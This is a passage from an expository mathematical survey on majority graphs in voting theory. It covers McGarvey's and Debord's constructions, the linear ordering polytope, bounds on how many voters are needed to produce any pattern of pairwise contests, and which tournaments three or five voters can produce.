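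*Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) uses this device for a graph in which the margins are all different and run from 1 to E, where E = n(n − 1)/2 is the number of contests. Doubling turns them into 2, 4, …, 2E, so the couples contain E(E + 1) voters in all, which is 42 for four candidates and 2,070 for ten. *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* (2025) starts from only an ordering of the contests from the weakest win to the strongest, with equal places allowed. It gives ties a margin of 0, the weakest wins 2, the next weakest 4, and so on. Debord's theorem then guarantees that votes with these margins exist.

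### A fixed number of voters

So far the electorate has been as large as the construction required. Now fix the number of voters at N. If N has the right parity and is at least the cost of the construction, opposite pairs of ballots fill the remaining places. Below that cost, real limits appear. The obvious one is that no margin can exceed N. The argument about the nine voters gives another, since it works for any three candidates:

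m(a, b) + m(b, c) + m(c, a) ≤ N.

This is the triangle inequality for margins. Applied to the opposite circle, it also shows that the sum is at least −N.

With three candidates, these limits are the only ones. Given N and a table of the right parity, let p, q and r be the numbers of voters who should rank a above b, b above c and c above a. We go through the voters in order, giving "a above b" to the first p, "b above c" to the next q and "c above a" to the next r, and returning to the first voter whenever we reach the end. No voter gets the same opinion twice, because none of the three numbers exceeds N. The triangle inequality and its reverse mean that p + q + r lies between N and 2N, so each voter gets one or two of the three opinions, and reversing the ones they did not get completes a ranking. In the example, N is 9 and the numbers are 6, 5 and 7, which gives the two abc, four cab and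 three bca ballots found above.

A two-thirds majority is a margin of N/3. If a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, each with more than two thirds of the votes, the three margins would add up to more than N, which is impossible. Condorcet's three ballots reach this limit, with two votes out of three in every contest.

Longer cycles can have larger majorities. With the ballots abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, each by 3–1, or three quarters of the votes. Every ranking disagrees with at least one of the j contests in a cycle of j candidates, so the average winning share around the cycle is at most (j − 1)/j. Cycles are still impossible if every contest, including those between candidates who are not adjacent in the cycle, is won by more than two thirds. Suppose a shortest cycle a→b→c→…→a has four or more candidates. If a beats c, skipping b gives a shorter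 cycle. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle of three. So a majority graph without ties that has any cycle has a cycle of three, and at least one majority in that cycle is at most two thirds. The four-ballot example has no cycle of three because a ties with c and b ties with d.

### The linear ordering polytope

For more candidates, it helps to treat rankings as points in space. With three candidates, give each ranking three coordinates, one for each of the statements "a above b", "b above c" and "c above a", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The six rankings are then six of the eight corners of a cube. The missing corners, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), are the circular preferences. An electorate corresponds to the average of its voters' points, whose coordinates are the vote shares, so the possible shares fill the solid whose corners are the six rankings. This solid has eight faces, six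 left over from the cube and two where the triangle inequalities cut off the missing corners.

With n candidates there are n(n − 1)/2 coordinates and n! corners. This solid is called the linear ordering polytope, and a table of vote shares is possible exactly when it lies in the polytope. Reinelt (1993), in *A Note on Small Linear-Ordering Polytopes*, lists the polytope's facets (flat outer faces), each of which gives one inequality that the shares must satisfy. For three, four and five candidates, the shares need only lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy the triangle inequalities. These conditions are not sufficient for six candidates, although some researchers around 1970 believed they were sufficient for any number.

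| Candidates | Facets |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 6 | 910 |
| 7 | 87,472 |
| 8 | 488,875,156 (conjectured) |

The last two counts come from SMAPO's *Linear ordering polytope*, a page in a library of polytope data at Heidelberg University. With six candidates, 70 of the 910 inequalities are of the two familiar kinds.

A table of margins can satisfy every triangle inequality even though no electorate can produce it. One such table has six candidates, a, b, c, A, B and C. Every voter ranks A above b and c, B above a and c, and C above a and b. All other contests are ties, including a against A, b against B and c against C. If a voter ranks a above A, the voter's order must include B above a above A above b, so B is above b. In the same way, C is above c. Each voter can therefore rank at most one small letter above its own capital. But the three ties require half the voters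 to do so for each letter, an average of 1.5 letters per voter.

The example violates a 3-fence inequality, which involves nine statements. All the voters agree on six of them, and the other three are "a above A", "b above B" and "c above C". Any ranking satisfies at most seven of the nine, so the shares of voters who agree with each statement add up to at most 7, but in the example they would have to add up to 7.5. Reinelt's list has 120 inequalities of this type, and the remaining 720 are Möbius ladder inequalities.

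These limits don't contradict Debord's theorem, which doesn't fix the number of voters. If the six wins have margins of 10 and the other contests are ties, all the margins are even, and sixty voters can produce them. The triangle inequalities alone would allow ten voters, but the 3-fence inequality requires at least twelve.

Reinelt thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever find a complete list for every n, because finding the ranking that agrees most with a table of pairwise votes amounts to finding the best corner of this polytope, an NP-hard problem. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) reports similar doubts. That paper approaches the polytope from models of choice, in which one person chooses repeatedly between pairs of options and the frequencies may or may not fit a random ranking. By Debord's theorem, checking the parity of the table is enough to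 decide whether votes exist when the electorate is unlimited, but when the shares are prescribed, no complete list of conditions is known beyond a handful of candidates.

### How decisive can every majority be?

McGarvey's construction produces every pattern, but with small margins. With a hundred candidates and no ties, each contest has a margin of 2 among 9,900 voters, or about one vote in 5,000. Gil Kalai asked how much larger the margins could be, and in 2002 Alon answered this up to a constant factor in *Voting paradoxes and digraphs realizations*. For some constant c > 0, every pattern on n candidates comes from an electorate in which each prescribed win has a margin of at least c/√n of the votes. His proof works with c = 1/16, which guarantees one vote in 160 for a hundred candidates, and he did not try to find the best value. If the pattern has no arc between two candidates, his definition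 allows any outcome for that pair, so the result does not guarantee ties. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) restates the bound as a majority share that exceeds one half by at least a constant times 1/√n.

The proof begins with single rankings. For any weights on the arcs of the pattern, a random ranking agrees with half of the total weight on average, and Alon shows that some ranking agrees with at least a fraction 1/2 + c/√n. He splits the candidates at random into two groups so that the arcs between the groups carry at least half the weight, and then splits the smaller group at random again. For a candidate in the larger group, the arcs to and from the two halves of the other group are typically out of balance by something like the square root of the number of terms, as heads and tails are in a run of coin tosses. This imbalance produces the √n in the bound. Collecting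 the candidates whose imbalance goes the same way gives two sets, Z and C, with more weight on the arcs from Z to C than on those from C to Z. A ranking that puts Z above C and orders everything else at random agrees on average with half of the total weight plus half of that excess.

The next step turns one good ranking for each set of weights into one electorate for all the arcs. It uses a game in which one player picks an arc and the other picks a ranking, and the second player wins a point if the ranking agrees with the arc. However the first player mixes the arcs, the second has a ranking that wins with probability at least 1/2 + c/√n. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the second player therefore has a single random mixture of rankings that does this well against every arc. The mixture gives the proportion of voters who hold each ranking. If a large constant times n log n voters are drawn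 from it, then with positive probability every contest keeps at least half of its excess over 1/2, so some actual list of ballots works.

No method can guarantee every contest a margin larger than a constant times N/√n for all patterns. W. Fernandez de la Vega proved in 1983 that in almost every large tournament, the number of arcs a ranking agrees with exceeds half of the total by at most a constant times n^{3/2}, out of roughly n²/2 arcs. If every contest had a margin of qN, the voters' rankings would agree with a fraction (1 + q)/2 of the arcs on average, so at least one ranking would do at least that well. In these tournaments, q is therefore at most a constant times 1/√n. The two-thirds bound applies to any tie-free pattern with a cycle, however few the candidates. The 1/√n limit tightens as candidates are added, so in almost all patterns on many candidates, at least one contest must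 be nearly even.

The limit depends on how many prescribed contests each candidate is in. If no candidate is in more than d arcs, Alon's guarantee improves to c/√d, however many candidates there are. A circle of a thousand candidates with no other arcs can therefore have margins that are a fixed share of the electorate. Ballots that rotate the circle, such as abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, do far better than the general guarantee, since the winner of each prescribed contest gets all the votes but one.

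Alon also describes how to turn such ballots into dice. Given k ballots on n candidates, each candidate v gets a k-sided die whose side for ballot j shows jn + 1 minus v's place on that ballot. Condorcet's ballots abc, bca and cab give a the numbers 3, 4 and 8, b the numbers 2, 6 and 7, and c the numbers 1, 5 and 9. Die a beats die b in five of the nine possible rolls, b beats c in five, and c beats a in five. Comparisons between sides from different ballots cancel out over all the rolls, so only comparisons between sides from the same ballot decide which die has the advantage.

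### Drawing a graph instead of an election

Researchers who study voting rules rarely need any of these refinements. To show that a rule can give a bad result, they draw a graph with suitable margins and cite Debord's theorem to show that ballots with those margins exist. Minimax, for instance, can elect a candidate who loses to every other candidate. Let a beat b, b beat c and c beat a by 6 each, and let all three beat d by 2. Each of a, b and c has a defeat by 6, while d's worst defeat is by 2, so minimax elects d. All the margins are even, so the theorem guarantees that such an election exists, and there is no need to write out the 24 ballots that the construction would give.

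*Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) treats margin-based voting rules as functions of a weighted tournament. It uses McGarvey's and Debord's theorems to get from tournaments back to votes, so results about these graphs also apply to elections.

McGarvey's theorem is enough for only part of the argument in Holliday's *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting* (2024). Positive involvement requires that adding a voter who ranks x first never turns x from a winner into a loser. Holliday proves that no rule satisfies it together with four other conditions: the rule must elect any candidate who beats every other head-to-head, never elect one who loses to every other head-to-head, allow a single extra voter to break any tie for the win, and depend only on the order of the margins by size. The last condition lets Holliday use Debord's theorem to treat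 a rule as a function of graphs with ordered arcs, and his proof consists of five such graphs on four candidates.

In the first graph c beats b by 17, a beats c by 15, b beats a by 13, b beats d by 11, d beats c by 3 and d beats a by 1. Candidate c cannot win here. Suppose c did win, and add 14 voters who rank c first and a second. Then a beats everyone, including c by one vote, so a must be the only winner, but positive involvement requires c to keep winning. This step uses parity, because 13 and 15 differ by two and so 14 new voters can reverse a's defeat by b without reversing a's win over c. A similar argument excludes b, which leaves a and d.

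Suppose d wins. Adding three voters with the ranking dbac changes the order of the margins, and d must still win. But we can also reach this order by starting from a different graph, in which d loses to everyone and only b can win, and adding voters who rank b first. So b must win too, and the other conditions forbid such a tie. The same argument with the remaining two graphs rules out a.

Debord's theorem gives votes for each graph separately, but the argument needs pairs of profiles that differ only by some extra voters with the same first choice. Holliday therefore found the ballots by integer linear programming, a computer search for whole numbers that satisfy given linear constraints. For the first graph, the search found a profile with 45 voters, whereas Debord's construction would use at least 57. No smaller electorate has these margins, because the margins around the cycle formed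 by c, b and a sum to 17 + 13 + 15 = 45.

Ding and colleagues use the specific ballots in Debord's construction, as well as the fact that a profile with the prescribed margins exists. Their proof that Neutral Reversal and Preferential Equality characterise margin-based rules converts every profile with an even number of voters into the Debord profile for its margins. Each opposite pair they add to let a voter swap two neighbouring candidates becomes a couple after the swap. Once the original voters have been removed and couples for opposite arcs have cancelled, only Debord's profile remains, so any two such profiles with the same margins are converted into the same profile.

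## How many voters does the worst pattern need?

McGarvey's construction uses up to 9,900 voters for a hundred candidates, but far fewer are enough for any pattern. Bachmeier and colleagues call the smallest number of voters that produces a given majority graph its majority dimension. The upper bound on the majority dimension of any pattern on n candidates fell from n(n − 1) in 1953 to n + 2 in 1959 and to a constant times n/log n in 1964. A simple counting argument shows that the 1964 bound can be improved by at most a constant factor.

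If a pattern has ties, its majority dimension is even, because a tie requires an even number of voters. Otherwise it is odd, because removing any one voter from an even electorate leaves a tie-free pattern unchanged.

### How one couple settles many contests

McGarvey's couples agree about a single contest each, although two ballots can agree about many.

Suppose a should beat b₁, …, bᵣ, and every other contest should be a tie. This pattern is a star with a at its centre. Let x₁, …, xₛ be the remaining candidates. Two ballots produce the star:

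- a b₁ … bᵣ x₁ … xₛ
- xₛ … x₁ a bᵣ … b₁

Both voters rank a above every bᵢ, and they disagree about every other pair. If a should lose to the bᵢ instead, both voters rank a directly below them. Each candidate and the candidates it beats form a star, so n pairs of voters can produce any pattern. For a hundred candidates, this already reduces the number of voters from 9,900 to 200.

A star has only one candidate on one side, but two ballots are still enough when both sides are large. In *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings*, Erdős and Moser (1964) consider a group of candidates with a top level T and a lower level L, in which every member of T beats every member of L and there are no other arcs. Let T̄ and L̄ be the two levels in reverse order. The ballots T L and T̄ L̄ produce this pattern, because both voters rank T above L and they disagree about every pair within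 a level, so those pairs tie.

Several such groups can share the same two voters, provided that no candidate belongs to more than one group. Erdős and Moser call the resulting pattern bilevel. With groups (T₁, L₁), …, (T_g, L_g), the ballots are

- T₁ L₁ T₂ L₂ … T_g L_g
- T̄_g L̄_g … T̄₂ L̄₂ T̄₁ L̄₁

Within each group, the two ballots work as before. Candidates from different groups appear in opposite orders on the two ballots, so they tie. A candidate with no arcs counts as a group with an empty lower level. If half of a hundred candidates should beat the other half, one pair of ballots settles 2,500 of the 4,950 contests.

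Two voters cannot produce the arcs a→b and b→c while leaving a and c tied, because both would have to rank a above b and b above c, and therefore a above c. Bilevel graphs avoid this problem because no candidate in them beats one rival and loses to another.

McGarvey's construction uses eight voters for the four-candidate circle a→b→c→d→a, but four are enough because the circle's arcs split into two bilevel graphs. The arcs a→b and c→d share no candidate, and the recipe gives the ballots abcd and cdab. The arcs b→c and d→a give bcda and dabc. Fewer than four voters cannot produce the circle, because its two ties rule out an odd number of voters and two voters never produce a cycle.

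Large patterns with enough structure can be produced by very few voters. *Knockout Tournaments Admitting All Candidates as Winners* (De Baets and De Santis, 2024) constructs ballots under which any candidate could win a knockout competition if the organisers chose the right draw. The construction needs nine voters for eight candidates and only four more each time the number of candidates doubles. Placing two copies of a pattern side by side, with all contests between them tied, takes no extra voters if the number of voters is even, because half can put the first copy on top and half the second. Each candidate in the first copy must then beat those in the second whose numbers have the same parity as its own, and lose to the rest. The first copy's wins form one bilevel graph and the second copy's wins form another. Two couples, or four voters, therefore settle all the contests between the copies,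 and 37 voters are enough for 1,024 candidates.

### Two candidates at a time

Richard Stearns's 1959 paper, "The voting problem", reduced the cost to about one voter per candidate. The idea is to settle all the wins of two candidates with one couple. Take candidates a and b, and sort the others by who beats them: P for those who lose only to a, Q for those who lose to both, R for those who lose only to b, and S for those who lose to neither. The two ballots are

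- S a P b Q R
- b R̄ a Q̄ P̄ S̄

Both voters rank a above P and Q, and b above Q and R. They disagree on every other pair of candidates, including a and b. De Baets and De Santis used Stearns's method for eight candidates, numbered 1 to 8, and their first two voters cast the ballots 8 1 5 2 3 4 6 7 and 2 7 6 4 1 3 5 8. Here candidate 1 beats 3 and 5, candidate 2 beats 3, 4, 6 and 7, and all other contests are ties.

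When the number of candidates n is even, one sorts them into n/2 pairs and takes one such couple of voters for each pair. Each couple creates the wins of its two candidates over candidates from other pairs. Only the n/2 contests within the pairs remain. They involve disjoint candidates, so they form a bilevel graph, and one more couple settles them all, for a total of n + 2 voters. For eight candidates this gives ten voters, with every win by six votes to four, and dropping one voter leaves the nine voters of the knockout construction. Stearns also showed that n + 1 voters are enough when n is odd.

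Fiol's *A Note on the Voting Problem* (2012, dating from 1992) gives a method that saves a few more voters when there are no ties. The method adds two candidates and two voters to an existing profile. Suppose r voters already produce the right pattern on the old candidates, with r odd, and the new candidates are a and b, where a should beat b. Of the old voters, (r + 1)/2 rank b first and a last, and the other (r − 1)/2 do the opposite. Candidate b then beats everyone by one vote, and a loses to everyone by one vote.

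The two new voters only have to correct the exceptions. Let P be the old candidates who should beat b but not lose to a, Q those who should beat b and lose to a, R those who should lose to both, and S those who should lose to b and beat a. The new ballots are

- P a Q b R S
- S̄ a R̄ Q̄ P̄ b

The two voters both rank a above b, Q and R, and b below P and Q. Each agreement moves a margin by 2, which reverses a one-vote result. The two voters disagree on every other pair, so the other one-vote results stand, including a's losses to P and S and b's wins over R and S. Starting from one voter and one candidate, c, the method turns the pattern a→b→c→a into the ballots of Condorcet's paradox, bca, abc and cab.

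The construction needs fewer voters if it starts with several candidates who already form a ranking among themselves, because a single voter can produce that part. One can find them by taking the candidate with the most wins, who beats at least half of the others, discarding everyone that candidate does not beat, and repeating. This always gives at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 candidates. The remaining candidates then join two at a time, with two more voters for each pair. Let k = ⌊log₂ n⌋. Fiol's bound is n − k voters if n and k have different parity, and n − k + 1 otherwise. For a hundred candidates, k is 6, so the construction starts from a ranking of six candidates and adds 47 pairs, which takes 1 + 94 = 95 voters.

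Bachmeier and colleagues quote Fiol's bound for all patterns, but its proof requires an odd number of voters, so it covers only patterns without ties. For patterns with ties among a hundred candidates, the bound to use is Stearns's 102 voters.

### Removing the largest bilevel graph

Each of Stearns's couples settles at most about 2n contests. About n²/2 contests need settling, so the method needs at least about n/2 voters. Erdős and Moser found couples that each settle a constant multiple of n log n contests.

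Why such couples exist is easiest to see in a pattern without ties. If we pick k candidates at random, a typical candidate, who beats about half of the field, beats all k with probability about 1/2ᵏ. Candidates with unusually many wins raise the average probability by more than those with few lower it, so the average over all candidates is at least roughly 1/2ᵏ. With k = ½ log₂ n this is 1/√n, so on average at least about √n candidates beat the whole set, and some set must lose to at least the average number. For a million candidates, this gives ten candidates who all lose to the same thousand, and hence a group with 10,000 arcs.

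One can then set these candidates aside and look for another group among the rest. Each group uses only about √n candidates, so the search can be repeated on the order of √n times before too few remain. The groups don't overlap, so together they form one bilevel graph. Each group has on the order of √n log n arcs, so two voters can produce on the order of n log n arcs in total.

Erdős and Moser's procedure repeatedly finds the bilevel graph with the most arcs in the pattern, assigns it a couple, and deletes its arcs. If every couple settled about n log n contests, the pattern would need about n²/(n log n) = n/log n couples.

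As arcs disappear, however, the pattern thins out and the largest bilevel graph shrinks. Their main lemma controls this. If the number of remaining arcs lies between n²/2^{2r+3} and n²/2^{2r+1}, and r is not too large, there is a bilevel graph with at least

n log n / ((r + 1) · 2^{r+15})

arcs, where log is the natural logarithm. When r rises by one, the number of arcs falls by a factor of four, but the guaranteed bilevel graph only roughly halves. Clearing each successive stage therefore takes roughly half as many couples as the stage before, apart from the slowly growing factor r + 1. The number of couples for stage r is at most 2¹⁵ · (r + 1)/2^{r+1} · n/log n, and since the terms (r + 1)/2^{r+1} add up to 2, all the stages together use at most 2¹⁶ · n/log n couples.

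The lemma stops applying once fewer than n²/(log n)¹³ arcs remain, but a cruder argument is enough for those. Any connected pattern on v candidates contains a tree with v − 1 arcs. These arcs split into four bilevel graphs, according to whether an arc is an odd or even number of steps from a chosen starting point and which way it points. One of the four has at least a quarter of the tree's arcs. Any e arcs therefore contain a bilevel graph with at least √e/8 of them. Removing such graphs one after another clears the remaining arcs with at most about 16√e couples, which is negligible compared with n/log n.

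The proof shows that the couples exist, but Fiol points out that, unlike McGarvey's and Stearns's methods, it does not give the ballots directly. This matters for hardness proofs, which have to produce the ballots quickly, because the number of steps needed to search through all sets of ½ log₂ n candidates grows faster than any fixed power of n.

### Counting the profiles

The lower bound takes a few lines. Each voter chooses one of n! rankings, so m voters can cast at most (n!)ᵐ different profiles. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 contests has three possible results, so there are 3^{n(n−1)/2} patterns. Each profile produces only one pattern. If m voters can produce every pattern, then

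(n!)ᵐ ≥ 3^{n(n−1)/2}, and so m ≥ n(n − 1) ln 3 / (2 ln n!).

For a hundred candidates there are about 10¹⁵⁸ rankings and about 10²³⁶² patterns, so fourteen voters can produce fewer than one pattern in 10¹⁵⁰. The worst pattern therefore needs at least 15 voters. Almost all patterns contain a tie, which an odd number of voters cannot produce, so some pattern needs at least 16.

| Voters for the worst pattern | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
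|---|---|---|---|
| McGarvey, at most | 90 | 9,900 | 999,000 |
| Stearns, at most | 12 | 102 | 1,002 |
| Fiol, at most (no ties) | 7 | 95 | 991 |
| Counting and parity, at least | 4 | 16 | 94 |

Since ln n! is close to n ln n for large n, the counting bound grows like ½ ln 3 · n/ln n, or about 0.55 n/ln n. Bachmeier and colleagues credit this figure to Stearns. Together with Erdős and Moser's construction, this bound shows that the worst-case number of voters is n/log n up to a constant factor.

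Leaving out ties doesn't change the growth rate. The number of patterns falls to 2^{n(n−1)/2}, and the constant in the lower bound drops from 0.55 to about 0.35. For a hundred candidates, counting patterns shows that the worst one needs at least 10 voters. Without ties the minimum must be odd, so the worst pattern needs between 11 and 95.

Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, sharpen the count by considering only patterns in which the candidates' numbers of wins are as equal as possible. For an odd number m of voters, they show that once each candidate's number of wins is fixed, any m − 1 of the voters determine the pattern. The remaining voter affects only the contests that the others leave tied, and that voter's choices there contain no cycle because they come from a ranking. Two different cycle-free ways of settling these contests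 can't give every candidate the same number of wins, because the contests on which they differed would then form cycles. The count therefore compares these balanced patterns with (n!)^{m−1} profiles instead of (n!)ᵐ. There are enough balanced patterns for this to help when there are few voters, but it doesn't affect the constant for large n.

Counting proves that demanding patterns exist, and even that almost all patterns are demanding, but it doesn't identify a single one.

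### The gap in the constant

The constant in the lower bound is 0.55, while adding up Erdős and Moser's stages gives an upper bound of 2¹⁷ = 131,072 times n/log n voters. For a hundred candidates that is about 2.8 million voters, hundreds of times more than McGarvey needs. Their bound is smaller than Stearns's n + 2 only when the number of candidates has nearly 57,000 digits. Erdős and Moser were interested in the growth rate and did not try to keep the constant small.

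John Moon's textbook *Topics on Tournaments* (1968) contains a slightly better version of the main lemma. *Errata for “Topics on Tournaments”* (2026) gives the denominator as (r + 3) · 2^{r+11} instead of (r + 1) · 2^{r+15}. For patterns of the same density, that makes the guaranteed bilevel graph between five and sixteen times as large. Even if this reduced the constant sixteenfold, the constant would still be about 8,000, and the bound would improve on Stearns's only when the number of candidates had more than 3,500 digits.

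Nobody seems to have done substantially better since. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan cite the 1959 and 1964 papers for the growth rate. So do Shapira and Yuster (2026) in *On Ramsey Properties of k-Majority Tournaments*, where they put it in terms of candidates and say that 2k − 1 voters can produce every pattern without ties on up to about k log k candidates. They study patterns that 2k − 1 voters produce on n candidates, and how large two equal groups are guaranteed to exist such that everyone in one group beats everyone in the other. To show that the groups can't always be larger than a constant times n/k, they start from a random pattern on as many candidates as 2k − 1 voters can always handle, and build larger patterns by repeatedly replacing each candidate with a copy of the whole pattern. The logarithm matters for this result, but the constant in front of it doesn't. A Stearns-type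 bound, with about k candidates instead of k log k, would weaken their limit by a factor of log k.

Alon's conversion turns k ballots into dice with k sides, so on the order of n/log n sides are enough to reproduce any pattern without ties on n candidates. Glenn Hurlbert and Hal Kierstead had previously proved an upper bound of a constant times n sides.

Small cases suggest that the true number is closer to the counting bound. For twelve candidates without ties, counting gives at least 3 voters, Fiol's method uses 9, and the exact answer is 5. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* shows by exhaustive computation that five voters are enough, and an earlier result shows that three voters cannot produce every pattern even on eight candidates. However, twelve candidates are far too few for n/log n to be a useful estimate.

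Erdős and Moser ended their paper by asking whether the worst-case number of voters, divided by n/log n, tends to a limit. They considered the question well beyond their methods. They also could not show that the limit, if it exists, is larger than ½ ln 3, the lower bound that counting gives. That bound may therefore still be almost exact for large n.

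## Which patterns are beyond three or five voters?

With any fixed number of voters, some patterns are impossible once there are enough candidates. A majority graph is k-inducible if some profile of exactly k voters produces it. The smallest such k is its majority dimension, which is odd for tournaments and even for graphs with ties.

A single voter produces only tournaments that match a ranking, so the first case that needs any analysis is two voters.

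### Two voters

Two voters produce an arc from a to b only if both rank a above b, and they produce a tie whenever they disagree. Bachmeier and colleagues restate for majority graphs a result that Dushnik and Miller published in 1941. Two voters can produce a graph exactly when it meets two conditions:

- The arcs are transitive, so that a→b and b→c always come with a→c.
- One can draw an arrow along every tied pair in such a way that the arrows are transitive too.

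Any graph that two voters produce meets both conditions. If both voters rank a above b and b above c, both rank a above c, so the arcs are transitive. The arrows on the tied pairs can follow one voter's ranking. If a ties with b, b ties with c, and this voter ranks a above b above c, then the other voter must rank c above b above a. So a and c also tie, and their arrow runs from a to c, as transitivity requires.

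Conversely, given suitable arrows, let one voter follow the arcs and the arrows, and let the other follow the arcs and the reversed arrows. Each voter then has a preference on every pair, and these preferences contain no cycle. If they did, they would contain a cycle of three, a→b→c→a. At least two of its steps would be of the same kind, both arcs or both arrows, say a→b and b→c. Transitivity would then give a→c, which contradicts c→a.

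A graph with transitive arcs may still be impossible for two voters to produce. In the six-candidate example of the 3-fence inequality, A beats b and c, B beats a and c, C beats a and b, and all other pairs tie. The arcs are trivially transitive because no candidate both wins and loses. But two voters would have to agree on all six arcs, and by the 3-fence inequality no electorate can agree unanimously on them while tying every other pair. Fast algorithms can test both conditions and so recognise the graphs that two voters produce.

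### Three voters

Bachmeier and colleagues extended this to three voters. A tournament is 3-inducible exactly when its arcs split into two groups, one transitive and the other acyclic and able to be made transitive by reversing arcs where necessary. The first group contains the contests on which voters 1 and 2 agree, and the second contains those on which they tie, which voter 3 decides. The second group is acyclic because it follows voter 3's ranking, and it can be made transitive by Dushnik and Miller's condition on tied pairs. Conversely, given such a split, two voters can produce the first group with ties elsewhere, and a third voter whose ranking follows the second group breaks those ties.

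In Condorcet's cycle a→b→c→a, the voters with rankings abc and bca agree only that b is above c. The other two arcs, c→a and a→b, follow the ranking of the third voter, cab. Reversing c→a turns these two arcs into a→c and a→b, which are transitive because neither arc starts where the other ends.

*Recognizing k-inducible Digraphs is NP-complete* (Brandt and Frank, 2026) gives a more symmetric version of the condition. Three voters can produce a tournament exactly when its arcs can be coloured with three colours so that every cycle contains all three. An arc's colour identifies the voter, if any, who ranks its loser above its winner. No arc can have two such voters, and an arc with none can take any colour. Each voter agrees with all the arcs in the other two colours, so those arcs contain no cycle. Conversely, given such a colouring, the arcs in any two colours contain no cycle and so extend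 to a ranking, and the three rankings give every arc at least two votes.

It follows that each voter dissents from exactly one arc of every cycle of three candidates, or cyclic triangle. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan show that conditions on sets of three candidates are enough to decide whether three voters can produce a given pattern. They label each arc with the one voter who dissents from it, or as unanimous. The three arcs of a cyclic triangle must each have a different dissenter. Where a→b, b→c and a→c, no voter may dissent from a→c alone, or from both a→b and b→c without also dissenting from a→c. These rules keep each voter's preferences free of cyclic triangles and therefore of all cycles. A program based on them takes about 20 microseconds to decide whether three voters can produce a given ten-candidate tournament.

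### Eight candidates are too many for three voters

Let N(k) be the smallest number of candidates for which there is a tournament that k voters cannot produce. N(3) = 8 is the only value known for k ≥ 3. In 2009, Shepardson and Tovey found an eight-candidate tournament that three voters cannot produce, and in 2013 Eggermont, Hurkens and Woeginger checked by computer that three voters can produce every tournament on seven candidates.

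There are 6,880 tournaments on eight candidates, counting those that differ only in the candidates' names as one, and three voters cannot produce 96 of them. All 96 contain the same arrangement of 20 arcs, and the directions of the other eight arcs make no difference. Any ranking agrees with at most 13 of the 20 arcs, so three voters agree with them at most 3 × 13 = 39 times. A majority for every arc requires at least 2 × 20 = 40 agreements.

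With more candidates, the exceptions soon become the rule. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan counted them up to eleven candidates.

| Candidates | Tournaments | Beyond three voters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,880 | 96 | 1.4% |
| 9 | 191,536 | 17,674 | 9.2% |
| 10 | 9,733,056 | 2,830,464 | 29% |
| 11 | 903,753,248 | 521,128,000 | 58% |

Most of the nine-candidate exceptions contain the 20-arc arrangement. The other 1,054 do not, and explaining them took 40 further arrangements.

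### Predictability

The count of 39 against 40 is a special case of a general test. Shepardson and Tovey defined the predictability of a tournament as the largest α for which some electorate, of any size, gives every arc at least a fraction α of its votes. Predictability is also the value of the game in Alon's proof about large margins, which is the best chance of winning that the player who picks a ranking can guarantee against the player who picks an arc.

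Either player's strategy gives a bound on the predictability. If an electorate gives every arc 60 per cent of the votes, the predictability is at least 0.6. If arcs can be picked at random so that no ranking agrees with the pick more than 65 per cent of the time, it is at most 0.65. Picking uniformly from the 20 arcs above gives this upper bound, because no ranking agrees with more than 13 of them and 13/20 = 0.65.

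If an odd number k of voters produces a tournament, every arc has at least (k + 1)/2 votes, so the tournament's predictability must be at least (k + 1)/(2k). This minimum is 2/3 for three voters and 3/5 for five. By the two-thirds bound, no tournament with a cycle has a predictability above 2/3, so three voters can produce such a tournament only if its predictability is exactly 2/3.

The Paley tournament on 11 candidates fails this test. Number the candidates from 0 to 10 and let i beat j when j − i is 1, 3, 4, 5 or 9 modulo 11, which are the non-zero squares. For any two candidates, exactly one of the two differences is on this list, so there are no ties, and each candidate beats five others. The same construction works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Adding a constant to all the numbers, or multiplying them all by a non-zero square, preserves the arcs, and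 combining these operations can take any arc to any other. It is therefore optimal for the arc player to choose evenly among all 55 arcs, and the predictability is the largest number of arcs that a single ranking can agree with, divided by 55.

The tournament has 55 cyclic triangles, and each arc is in three of them. Every ranking reverses at least one arc in each triangle, so it reverses at least 19 of the 55 arcs and agrees with at most 36. Three rankings therefore agree with the arcs at most 108 times in total. Three voters cannot produce this tournament, because at least two of them would have to agree with each arc, which requires 110 agreements.

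The true maximum is 35, according to Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, and the ranking 10, 8, 0, 4, 9, 1, 2, 5, 3, 6, 7 reaches it. The predictability is therefore 35/55, or about 0.636, which is between 3/5 and 2/3. Five voters can produce the tournament, so its majority dimension is 5. The 2017 text by Bachmeier and colleagues gives 3, which must be a misprint because the triangle count rules out 3. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan's companion paper, *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, attributes the figure 5 to the 2019 journal version of the 2017 text.

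### High predictability is not enough

Shepardson and Tovey asked whether, conversely, k voters can produce every tournament that reaches the threshold. Three voters can do this when there are at most nine candidates. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan then checked all ten-candidate tournaments and found exactly 1,013 that have a predictability of 2/3 but that three voters cannot produce.

An example that is easier to describe has eleven candidates, numbered 0 to 10, where i beats j when j − i is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6 modulo 11. Six voters can give every arc a majority of four to two. Each voter ranks the candidates by counting modulo 11, two of them in steps of one (starting from 10 and from 4), two in steps of two (from 7 and 8) and two in steps of three (from 2 and 3). Any five of these voters also produce the tournament, but no three rankings do, as Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan confirmed with three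 independent programs. Predictability allows rankings to be combined in any proportions, whereas with three voters each ranking's share must be a multiple of one third.

For three voters, the test fails only when the predictability is exactly 2/3. For five voters, it can also fail above the threshold. The Paley tournament on 43 candidates has 903 arcs, and no ranking agrees with more than 543 of them. Its predictability is therefore 543/903, just above 3/5, but five voters cannot produce this tournament.

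The proof first shows that at least two of the five voters must each agree with 542 or more arcs, out of a possible 543. A majority for every arc requires 3 × 903 = 2,709 agreements, and five voters can supply at most 5 × 543 = 2,715. Even if one voter agrees with 543 arcs, the other four need 2,166 agreements between them, so at least one of those four agrees with 542 or more.

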